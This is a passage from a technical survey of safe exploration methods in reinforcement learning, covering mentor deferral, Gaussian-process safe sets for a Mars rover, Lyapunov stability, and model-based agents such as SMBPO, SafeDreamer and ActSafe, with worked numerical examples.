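Mentee assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. Watching the mentor act changes these probabilities, and the size of the change is the information gained. The chance that Mentee defers at a given step is

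β = Σ_m Σ_k [1 / (m²(m + 1))] · min(1, η · V_{m,k} / m),

where *m* runs over all lengths of time, *k* runs from 0 to m − 1, and V_{m,k} is the information Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps under the mentor. The number η sets how readily it defers. This β is unrelated to the one in SAVED. Including periods that began a few steps ago makes the mentor more likely to stay in control long enough for a lesson that takes several steps.

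The weights in square brackets add up to 1 over all periods. If η is 0.1 and every period offers two bits of information per step, each minimum is 0.2, so Mentee defers 20% of the time. At ten bits per step, it always defers.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of Mentee deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot from the mentor forever. Once the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, so it would change its own policy if that policy did worse.

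The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The guarantee doesn't make Mentee safe overall, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. When Mentee acts for itself, it may wrongly generalise from what it has seen and destroy itself. The guarantee also compares Mentee with a mentor in the same position, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap only has to do as well as the mentor would from there.

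A simplified version of Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 squares with walls, traps and dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random, so Mentee had to learn for itself how to collect rewards. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

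Cohen and colleagues think that when the overseer can recognise dangerous actions, blocking them, as Saunders and colleagues did, is better because it interferes less with the agent. But a person may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and might not recognise the danger if an agent began it. Mentee avoids such sequences while exploring because the mentor chooses the actions.

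### Traps that an agent can learn about safely

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that no agent can learn safely in every environment with traps, but argues that it is possible in some, because safe actions may reveal which actions are dangerous. Her proposal, the expanding safety envelope, begins with the actions that are safe under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. The agent chooses among these at random, observes the results and rules out hypotheses. It then adds any other actions that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses and repeats the process.

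Suppose the dock robot knows that the floor is either dry or slippery throughout, and that a ramp to the charger is safe only if the floor is dry. Driving slowly on level ground is safe either way, and it shows how well the wheels grip. If they grip well, the robot can add the ramp to its set of safe actions. If driving on level ground provided no information about the ramp, the set would stop growing and the robot would never use the ramp.

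Checking whether safe learning is possible is NP-hard in general, but Kosoy argues that a computer can efficiently check whether this procedure will discover enough safe actions to find the best policy. She left open how much reward such an agent would lose while learning. More broadly, she advises optimism about unknowns that can be resolved with little loss and pessimism about those that would take a large loss to resolve.

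Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Their published comment on Kosoy's work is about her earlier method, from 2019, which also uses a mentor. In each state, her agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take there, and it can eventually find the best policy if the mentor sometimes takes the best action. Cohen and colleagues reply that this approach can't be used in their setting, which doesn't have a finite set of states. Cohen prefers to leave exploration to someone trusted.

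The disagreement is largely about what an agent can safely assume before it starts. If the assumptions behind a safety envelope are wrong, an action that looks safe under every hypothesis the agent considers may still be a trap.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing it can do beforehand reveals which is which, so it needs to ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent has to ask.

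In the model used by Plaut and colleagues, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes the chances and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. Under standard theory, an agent succeeds if its *average* error per step approaches zero, but a surgical robot that made 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million operations would have an error rate of only 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues instead require the agent's *total* extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows, along with the share of steps on which it asks for help.

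They first proved that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. It becomes possible when the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The proof also assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent follows advice that the mentor gave in situation *s′* when it is really in *s*, its chance of avoiding catastrophe can differ from the mentor's by at most

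L × (distance between *s* and *s′*),

for some fixed number L. With L at 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, the old advice adds at most one percentage point of risk.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn reward. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It predicts which action the mentor would take.
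2. It looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked because it was on unfamiliar ground and the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor and does as the mentor would.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It sometimes asks the mentor anyway, at random, to improve later predictions.

They proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks questions less and less often. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this one compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place but acted separately. An agent that chose the wrong door therefore remains behind the mentor at every later step.

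High reward follows from safety here because the agent uses only the mentor's answers and no information about rewards or risks. Its behaviour must therefore be safe under every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions, including ending up in worse states than the mentor would.

The number of questions depends heavily on how many variables it takes to describe a situation. Over a million steps, the agent asks at random in about 3% of familiar situations if they take one variable to describe, 10% if they take two and 53% if they take ten. It also asks in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

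The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and nobody knows how to build one for complex tasks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only their sizes would treat a dangerous case as familiar and would not ask the mentor for help.

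## Enlarging a set of states known to be safe: Mars terrain

Plaut and colleagues' agent reuses a mentor's advice when a new situation is close enough to an old one. An agent that can measure danger itself can reason the same way without a mentor. If the ground under a rover is nearly flat and slopes change only gradually, the ground a metre away can't be very steep. The rover can drive there, measure again and judge the next metre. By repeating this, it can expand a small area known to be safe into a large one without ever driving onto a slope to find out whether it is too steep.

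### Testing only what is almost certainly safe

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for choices that have no lasting effects, such as the settings of a machine. Each trial gives a noisy score, and the algorithm must never try a setting whose true score is below a fixed threshold. People must supply at least one safe setting to start from.

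SafeOpt judges untried settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby points have similar values. For every point, the model gives an estimate and a standard deviation, which is small close to a measurement and grows with distance. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimate and subtracting it gives the two ends of a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with high probability.

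SafeOpt also needs a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the true value can change per unit of distance. It certifies a new point as safe if, for some point it has already certified,

lower end of the interval − L × distance to the new point ≥ threshold.

Suppose a rover applies this rule to a map of square cells. Its safety margin in a cell measures how far the ground is from being too steep, so the threshold is zero. In one cell it estimates a margin of 0.5, give or take 0.1, and the margin changes by at most 0.2 from one cell to the next:

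| Distance from the cell | Lowest possible margin, starting from 0.4 | Lowest possible margin if the cell turns out to have 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 cells | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 cells | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 cells | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The rover can certify cells up to two away. These belong to its pessimistic safe set, the cells that are safe even if the true margin is at the low end of the interval. The rover can't yet certify a cell three away, but could if further measurements showed that the margin was 0.6. That cell belongs only to the optimistic safe set, which includes the pessimistic set and the cells that may turn out to be safe.

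The rover learns most about where it can go by measuring near the edge of the certified area. Measurements in the middle would improve the map there but certify no new cells. SafeOpt therefore keeps a list of *expanders*, certified points where a good result would certify new points, and a second list of certified points that might have the highest score. At each step it tests the point on either list with the widest confidence interval.

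Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified point with the highest optimistic score. On 100 random functions, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-scoring points at the border that had better points beyond them. They also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. SafeOpt explored much of the safe range and rarely chose an unsafe configuration, whereas an ordinary optimiser soon chose one. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to a drone's controller settings.

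### Getting there and getting back

SafeOpt can switch directly from any certified setting to any other, but a rover has to drive across the ground in between. It can't reach a flat hilltop if every route up is too steep. If it enters a crater with a flat floor, it can't get out again if the walls are too steep to climb.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to this problem. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the rover enter a cell only if the cell meets three conditions:

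- It is safe according to the confidence intervals.
- The rover can reach it in one move from the set it has already approved.
- From there, the rover can return to the approved set through safe cells, however many moves that takes.

The rover then picks the expander with the widest interval, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the map. It stops once it has estimated the margin at every expander to within a chosen accuracy.

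The return condition has the same purpose as Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that an explorer must be able to return to where it started. Their method had to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. SafeMDP needs less computation because it treats movement and safety separately. It assumes that the rover knows exactly which cell each move leads to and is uncertain only about which moves are safe.

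Turchetta and colleagues proved that, under these and some smoothness assumptions, the rover has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never breaking the limit. Within a finite number of measurements, it also finds every cell that any safe explorer with the same starting set and measurement accuracy could certify as safe.

### A rover beside a crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of Mars made from satellite images. The simulated rover explored an area of 120 by 70 metres in cells one metre wide. It was modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30°. The researchers set the limit at 25° to leave room for error, so the rover could climb at most 47 cm from one cell to the next. The area included a hill in one corner that the rover couldn't climb and a crater in another that it couldn't leave.

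They also ran versions with parts of the method missing. Each had 525 rounds of choosing a target and measuring, or stopped at its first unsafe move:

| Explorer | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| Without the preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Without the check for a way back | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
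| Without the slope limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison shows that, on this map, the rover needed both the slope limit and the check for a way back. It covers only one map, however, and the settings were less cautious than the theorem requires. The theorem sets the width of each confidence interval at √β standard deviations on either side, where

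β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ).

Here B limits how irregular the terrain can be, γ is how much *t* measurements could reveal about it, and δ is the permitted chance of a violation. With 100 measurements, a δ of 5% and γ as low as 1, the interval would have to extend more than 360 standard deviations each way, which is so wide that a rover using it would hardly move.

Turchetta and colleagues instead set β to 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model were correct, a slope that only just passed this check would still be steeper than 25° about 8% of the time. The rover's real limit is five degrees higher, which provides some protection. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the model's settings so that the rover stayed safe but still explored a reasonable amount, which is much easier with a stored map than on Mars.

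### Enough safe ground for the task

A rover usually explores for a purpose, such as collecting samples, and may not need to map every safe cell first. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, added an unknown reward to the problem. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first enlarges the certified area and then looks for reward inside it. In the second phase it estimates rewards optimistically, which is safe because the rover stays inside the certified area.

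Early stopping shortens the first phase. The rover plans as if every certified cell had the lowest reward consistent with the data, and every cell that is only possibly safe had the highest. If the best plan still stays inside the certified area, there is no reason to enlarge it. For example, if the best certified site yields at least 8 points a step and no possibly safe site could yield more than 7, the rover can stop expanding the area and start collecting reward. If an outside site could yield 12 and the trip wouldn't lose too much reward, the rover continues to expand the area.

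Wachi and Sui proved that, even with early stopping, the final policy is with high probability close to the best safe one. This version of early stopping can still allow long exploration, because it assumes that every possibly safe cell will turn out to be safe. A more practical version reduces the value of each cell outside the known safe set according to the chance that it is unsafe. It stops sooner but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward. Early stopping doesn't affect safety in either version, because it doesn't change which cells the rover may enter.

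### A cheaper map

The computation for a Gaussian process grows, with the standard method, with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements takes eight times the computation. This is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals of the weights, the squared weights and the weighted measurements for each cell. A new measurement changes the totals only in cells within a fixed distance λ of it, so each update takes the same time however much data the rover has collected.

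They also proved how wide the confidence interval must be. In the simplest case, every measurement within λ counts equally. After *n* such measurements, the interval extends on each side by

Lλ + (σ/n) · √(1 + n) · √(2 ln((2N/δ) · √(1 + n))),

where σ is the size of the measurement noise and N is the number of cells. The first term allows for real differences between a cell and its neighbours, which averaging can't remove. The second allows for noise and shrinks as data accumulate. With the values from their test on a 20 by 20 grid (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05), the interval is ±0.33 after one measurement, ±0.14 after ten and ±0.10 after a hundred. It can never be narrower than ±0.08.

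The safety theorem relies on all the intervals being correct at all times, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose they are correct and every cell certified so far is safe. A new cell's true margin is at least a certified cell's true margin minus L times the distance between them. The certified cell's true margin is at least the lower end of its interval, and the certification rule requires that lower end, minus L times the distance, to be at or above the threshold. The new cell is therefore safe too. Since the starting cells are safe and the rover enters only certified cells, it never breaks the limit.

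A second theorem limits how much less reward the final policy can earn than the best policy in the certified area. With the test's settings and a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is a little over 16 points. If the largest possible reward is 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the limit is about a sixth of the maximum total.

Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm on Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29° and randomly generated rewards. They compared it with SNO-MDP with early stopping:

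| Result | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward of the final policy | 0.98 | 0.57 |

The difference in exploration time is large and fits the theory. On the 20 by 20 grid, CoLSAFE-MDP's computing time also stayed almost constant between 50 and 300 rounds, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. The difference in violations comes from a single event on one map. Murali and colleagues also chose their own settings for SNO-MDP because they couldn't reproduce its published results with the original ones.

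Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 cells as safe and SNO-MDP certified 674. But they describe the grid as 40 by 40, which has only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of those were unsafe. Either the count or the description must be wrong, so the claim that CoLSAFE-MDP finds nearly three times as much safe ground needs checking. They use the same claim to explain the higher reward.

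The theorem may not cover this test either, because Murali and colleagues kept L at 0.08, the value from the artificial grid, and don't report checking it against the Martian terrain. They measure steepness by the tangent of the slope, which is 0.55 at the 29° limit. With L at 0.08, level ground would take at least seven cells to steepen to that limit, but the edge of a crater could be more abrupt. The algorithm also needs more measurements than SNO-MDP because it enlarges the safe area more cautiously. The extra measurements are worthwhile if computing is the bottleneck, but not if each one requires a long drive.

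### When the result of an action is also unknown

For all of these rovers, the result of each move is known in advance. That may not be true for a machine that has to balance, because it has to learn how it responds to its own motors. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to such machines. Its agent starts with a rough physical model and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors.

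The safe set here is a region of attraction, the states from which the current policy returns the machine to a target, such as standing upright, without leaving the region. Checking this directly would require following every path indefinitely. With a Lyapunov function, a standard tool of control theory, checking one step is enough.

The function *v* works like height in a bowl. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the policy decreases *v* from every state where *v* is below some level *c*, the machine never rises above *c* and eventually settles at the bottom, which is the target. This requirement is stricter than the barrier condition used in safety filters, which may let the machine stay away from the target forever as long as it remains safe.

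Because the model is uncertain, the agent requires the *highest* plausible height after the next step to be lower than the current height. Suppose the machine is at height 4 and the model predicts 3.2 for the next step. If the prediction could be off by 0.5, the next height is at most 3.7 and the state passes, but if it could be off by 1, the next height might be 4.2 and the state fails. The agent checks a fine grid of states this way, with a small allowance for the states between grid points. It then takes the largest *c* for which every state with a height below *c* passes.

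Exploration may briefly take the machine uphill. If *c* is 5 and the machine is at height 4, the agent can try an action with a predicted result of 4.4, give or take 0.5, because even 4.9 is inside the bowl. The current policy also serves as the fallback policy, since it then brings the machine back down. From the actions that pass this test, the agent picks one whose result is most uncertain. It uses the new data to improve its policy and calculate a new *c*.

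Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and exploration never takes the agent out of it. In an idealised version of their algorithm, the agent also eventually finds the largest region that the chosen Lyapunov function allows. The practical version lacks this second guarantee because finding the best policy exactly would take too much computation.

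They tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. The motor was too weak to prevent a fall once the pendulum tilted past a certain angle. The starting model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, and the policy based on it was safe only within a small range. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger and the policy returned the pendulum to upright much more effectively. The pendulum never fell during learning.

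As in the first Mars test, the confidence intervals were narrower than the theory requires. They extended two standard deviations each way, which makes each check likely to be right but gives less assurance that all of them are. The result is still encouraging because the starting model was wrong in ways real models often are.

If the bowl's shape fits the true safe region badly, the largest level that passes the test may leave out many safe states. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's expected future cost as the Lyapunov function, and mechanical energy is another common choice. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) describes training a neural network to find a better shape for the same kind of pendulum.

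### What has to be true before the first move

All of these methods need a safe place to start. For the rover, a single cell is enough if it can stay there safely. But the rover can certify only ground that it can reach through other safe ground. If a ditch crosses the plain, the rover will never explore the far side, however flat that side is. A method that searches over settings instead of ground may be cut off from the best ones in the same way. *GoSafe* (2021) points out that SafeOpt is guaranteed to find only the best setting connected to the starting set.

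A limit on how quickly danger can change is harder to justify. In the earlier example, the rover assumed that the margin changes by at most 0.2 a cell. If it can really change by 0.5, a cell two away from one with a margin of 0.5 may have a margin of −0.5, yet the rover has certified it as safe. If the rover instead assumes 0.5 to be careful, it can't certify even the neighbouring cell, because 0.4 − 0.5 is below zero. Measurements on gentle ground don't show how abruptly a crater begins, so they can't establish the right limit.

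The agent can also certify a point without L if the lower end of the Gaussian process's interval there is above the threshold. Sui and colleagues describe this option, and Turchetta and colleagues used it to certify moves in their Mars test. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* treats L as an extra, critical setting and proposes a way to choose measurements using only the Gaussian process. But the Gaussian process still depends on an assumption about how quickly the terrain varies, so an abrupt edge can make its intervals wrong too. The intervals also cover only the quantity that the rover measures, and flat ground may still be soft sand that traps the wheels.

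Knowing exactly where each move leads is another strong assumption, because wheels slip. Berkenkamp and colleagues relax it for a machine whose response is unknown but not random. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, learn both how a system moves and its chance of staying safe when there are random disturbances such as wind. Their method also needs a known safe way to control the machine and a reliable way to reset it between trials. They note that a chemical reactor can often be reset only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. The method limits the chance of being in an unsafe state at each moment, so the chance of at least one violation during a run can be higher than that limit.

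This method also assumes a known limit on how irregular the system is. If the limit is unknown, Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest overestimating it, which keeps exploration safe but may slow it down.

Finally, most of these methods check a grid of states, and as with computed shields, the grid soon becomes too large as variables are added. The pendulum has only two, its angle and its speed. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where it is needed. They also note that the check doesn't have to run in real time, because each certified policy stays safe to use while the computer works on the next. Researchers who work with larger systems often replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling system, but using the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty doesn't provide the same kind of proof.

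## Predicting future states with a learned model

An agent with a neural network dynamics model can make many of its mistakes in the model first. If the model predicts that a robot will roll off a dock, the agent can learn from the fall without any damage. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer predicted only the next step, and ReQueST used predicted behaviour to ask people questions. The agents in this section predict ten or more steps ahead and learn directly from the predictions.

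### How large a penalty has to be

Many dangers can be avoided with a short forecast. A car approaching a pedestrian only has to look far enough ahead to stop in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) builds on this idea. People specify which states are violations, but they don't have to identify the doomed states, from which every sequence of actions ends in a violation. These are much the same as Hans and colleagues' supercritical states. The main assumption is that a doomed state leads to a violation within H steps, whatever the agent does.

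In the model, a violation traps the agent for good, and it loses C points at every step from then on. To find how large C has to be, Thomas and colleagues compare the best result of a doomed choice with the worst result of a safe one:

1. After an action that leads to a doomed state, the agent can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps. It then loses C points a step for ever. With a discount factor of γ, the total is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).
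2. After an action that leads to a safe state, the agent can stay safe for ever and earn at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. That total is r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The safe action is always better if the second total is larger than the first, which means that

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the formula gives these values:

| Steps until a violation (H) | Smallest C | Total penalty, valued at the moment of violation |
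|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

With H at 10, an agent that can no longer avoid a violation could collect at most 9.6 points before it happens. Losing 0.11 points at every step afterwards is just enough to cancel them. If the violation comes later, the penalty must be larger, because the agent has longer to collect rewards and discounting shrinks the penalty more.

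The proof covers only environments without randomness. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a safe action carries a risk below some level p, and a doomed one causes a violation within H steps with a probability of at least q. For rewards from 0 to 1, a suitable penalty exists only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they note that q can't exceed p, so no suitable penalty exists. This is because one action's risk can be just below the permitted level and another's just above it, and a difference that small may not outweigh a difference in reward.

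A second theorem covers an imperfect model that predicts a set of possible next states. Such a model is calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. Suppose the agent judges every action by the worst state in that action's set. If at least one action still has a value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest value is safe. In unfamiliar places the set has to be large, so there may be no such action, and then the theorem does not guarantee safety.

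### Learning from imagined steps

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, SMBPO, starts with real data from random actions. After each real episode, it does the following:

1. It retrains several neural networks to predict the next state from all the data so far.
2. It calculates C from the lowest and highest rewards it has seen.
3. It starts from states the agent has really visited and predicts what the current policy would do over the next ten steps, using a randomly chosen network for each step.
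4. It updates the policy with a mixture of 10% real and 90% predicted steps.

The tests used four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. A one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid had to avoid falling over, and a running "cheetah" had to keep its head off the ground. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward contained no information about safety.

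SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than Recovery RL and three other methods with safety critics, with a fraction of their violations. Thomas and colleagues plot return against the running total of violations, averaged over five runs, but give no table of counts. With the penalty C set to zero, the same algorithm learned about as efficiently but had more violations, so the model wasn't enough to keep violations down without the penalty.

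Larger values of C reduced violations substantially but slowed learning. In theory, any C above the minimum makes the best policy safe, so the further improvement suggests that the trained policies fell short of the best ones in an accurate model. The algorithm also departs from the theorem by using the average of its networks' predictions. Thomas and colleagues found that this worked better than using the worst prediction, probably because the worst was too pessimistic and hindered exploration.

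### How errors grow and why planners find them

The ten-step forecast is a compromise. It should be longer than the time from a doomed state to a violation, but longer predictions are less accurate. The model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so early errors carry forward. After a few steps, the input may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse.

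Suppose a model misplaces the dock robot by 1 cm after one step. Each further step enlarges the existing error by 20% and adds another 1 cm. The error is about 26 cm after ten steps and 187 cm after twenty. Forecasts that start from real states and stop after ten steps avoid the larger errors that come later.

A planner makes the problem worse because it compares many plans and chooses the one with the best prediction. A plan can look best because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 50 points, and the errors in their predicted values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The plan that looks best will have a predicted value of about 66.

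The same selection can hide a danger. Suppose the route along the dock's edge is quick but deadly, and the model wrongly predicts that one in every 1,000 variations of it is safe. A planner that examines 3,000 variations will find about three that look quick and safe, and it will prefer them to a slower route whose outcome the model predicts accurately. A policy trained on imagined steps can also drift towards such errors, because training reinforces whatever scores well in the model.

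### Using disagreement as a warning

SMBPO's networks all learn from the same records, differing only in their random starting values and the order in which they receive the data. Training pushes them towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but they can disagree elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions gives a rough estimate of model uncertainty. Each network also predicts how much the result varies by chance. On a familiar but bumpy floor, all the networks may correctly predict the same wide range of stopping distances, and their agreement shows that more data would not narrow it.

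Suppose five networks predict how far the dock robot will roll before it stops:

| Floor | Predicted stopping distances | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar concrete | 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 cm | 40 cm | 41 cm |
| Unfamiliar steel plate | 30, 42, 55, 63 and 80 cm | 54 cm | 80 cm |

If the drop is 70 cm away, an agent that uses the average will drive onto the plate, while one that uses the longest distance will not. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) take a third approach in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. They add a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step, so they don't have to search for the worst plausible model.

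### Planning from camera images

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to safety. A world model compresses each image into a much smaller internal state and predicts how that state will change. Other parts of the model use the predicted states to estimate the reward, the cost and what the camera would show.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, add safety to DreamerV3, an agent that learns from a world model of this kind. One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action:

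1. It generates 500 random sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each.
2. It scales the predicted cost up to the length of a whole episode and compares it with the cost limit.
3. If enough sequences are within the limit, it keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It generates new sequences similar to the ones it kept. After six rounds it carries out the first action of a sequence from the final group, and then plans again.

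One predicted collision in 15 steps scales to a cost of about 67 over an episode of 1,000 actions. The limit in the image-based tests was 2, so the planner rejects such a sequence whenever it has enough better ones. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because small errors in the model give even a perfectly safe state a slightly positive predicted cost, so every plan would have exceeded a limit of zero.

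Since planning takes time, another version trains a policy in advance on imagined sequences, using a Lagrange multiplier to weight cost against reward. In five image-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, with 94.3% lower cost. The planning version earned more reward when the robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles. The trained policy was better at pushing a box because it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, a technique the planner had difficulty finding.

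On the button task, Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the simulator itself, so its predictions contained no model error. It still struggled to stay safe because it planned only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of the costs after that. SafeDreamer can use a learned safety critic to estimate those later costs.

The trained policy also did well in three driving simulators:

| Task | Method | Result | Average cost |
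|---|---|---|---|
| *Car-Racing*, without skidding | SafeDreamer | Reward of 763 | 0.04 |
| | DreamerV3 | Reward of 775 | 580 |
| *FormulaOne*, without hitting barriers | SafeDreamer | Reward of 25.3 | 0.43 |
| | DreamerV3 | Reward of 32.2 | 56.4 |
| *MetaDrive*, in traffic | SafeDreamer | Arrived in 100% of tests | 2.2 |
| | PPO with penalties | Arrived in 72% of tests | 14.1 |

In *MetaDrive*, the car learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense, but it was tested on only ten drives, all on the road where it had trained. These low costs were also measured after training had finished. SafeDreamer's first data came from random actions, and in *FormulaOne* it needed 1.5 million steps to bring its cost close to zero. The results show that a world model can help an agent learn safe behaviour quickly, but they don't show that the agent acts safely while it is learning.

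The model's accuracy about its surroundings mattered a good deal. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct its camera images, the cost no longer fell. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost model seemed to help, probably because such steps are rare.

### Exploring where the model is unsure

An agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data that would show a better policy to be safe. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, therefore begin with a phase in which the agent ignores reward and looks for model uncertainty. In each episode it chooses the policy π that

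maximises E[Σ σ(s_t, a_t)] subject to J_c(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible model f,

where σ measures how unsure the model is about the next state, and J_c(π, f) is the policy's expected cost if f is the true model. The agent is attracted to what it doesn't know but must stay within the budget even in the worst case. As its uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass this test, just as more cells became available to the Mars rover. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward under the same constraint.

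With a Gaussian process as the model and at least one policy known to be safe, As and colleagues proved that every episode probably stays within the expected cost budget. They also proved that after a finite number of episodes, the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. That number may be enormous, because the bound on it grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

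In practice, ActSafe did much better than the bound suggests. It incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration with a simulated pendulum and with a pole balanced on a cart. A version that relied on the average prediction and an earlier exploration method that did not account for safety were both unsafe. ActSafe's caution did lower its final reward.

For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models. A new ensemble cannot yet predict danger, so they gave every method 200,000 steps (200 full episodes in Safety Gym) to collect data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods and slightly less reward than LAMBDA. It also did much better than a reward-seeking version in three tasks that gave no reward until the robot succeeded, and exceeded the safety limit only once.

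In these tests, SafeDreamer's trained policy generally did worse on reward and safety than both LAMBDA and ActSafe, which contradicts Huang and colleagues' ranking. Huang and colleagues gave the robot front and rear cameras and lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from 25 to 2, whereas As and colleagues followed the original Safety Gym set-up. Given these differences, neither ranking is reliable far beyond its own test conditions.

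### Testing each policy in several models

Finding the worst plausible model is hard, and ActSafe only approximates the search. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a limited number of models at random and require the policy to stay within budget in all of them. If at least one of these models is close to reality, a policy that is safe in all of them should also be safe in reality. The budget in the models is slightly stricter than the real one, to allow for the remaining difference between the closest model and reality.

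The number of models needed depends on how likely a random one is to be close enough. If that chance is 10%, 29 models give a 95% chance that at least one is close enough. But a model has to be close in every state variable at once, so with seven variables and a 10% chance for each, the agent would need about 30 million models for the same 95% chance. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large, and they used 30 models in their tests with Gaussian processes.

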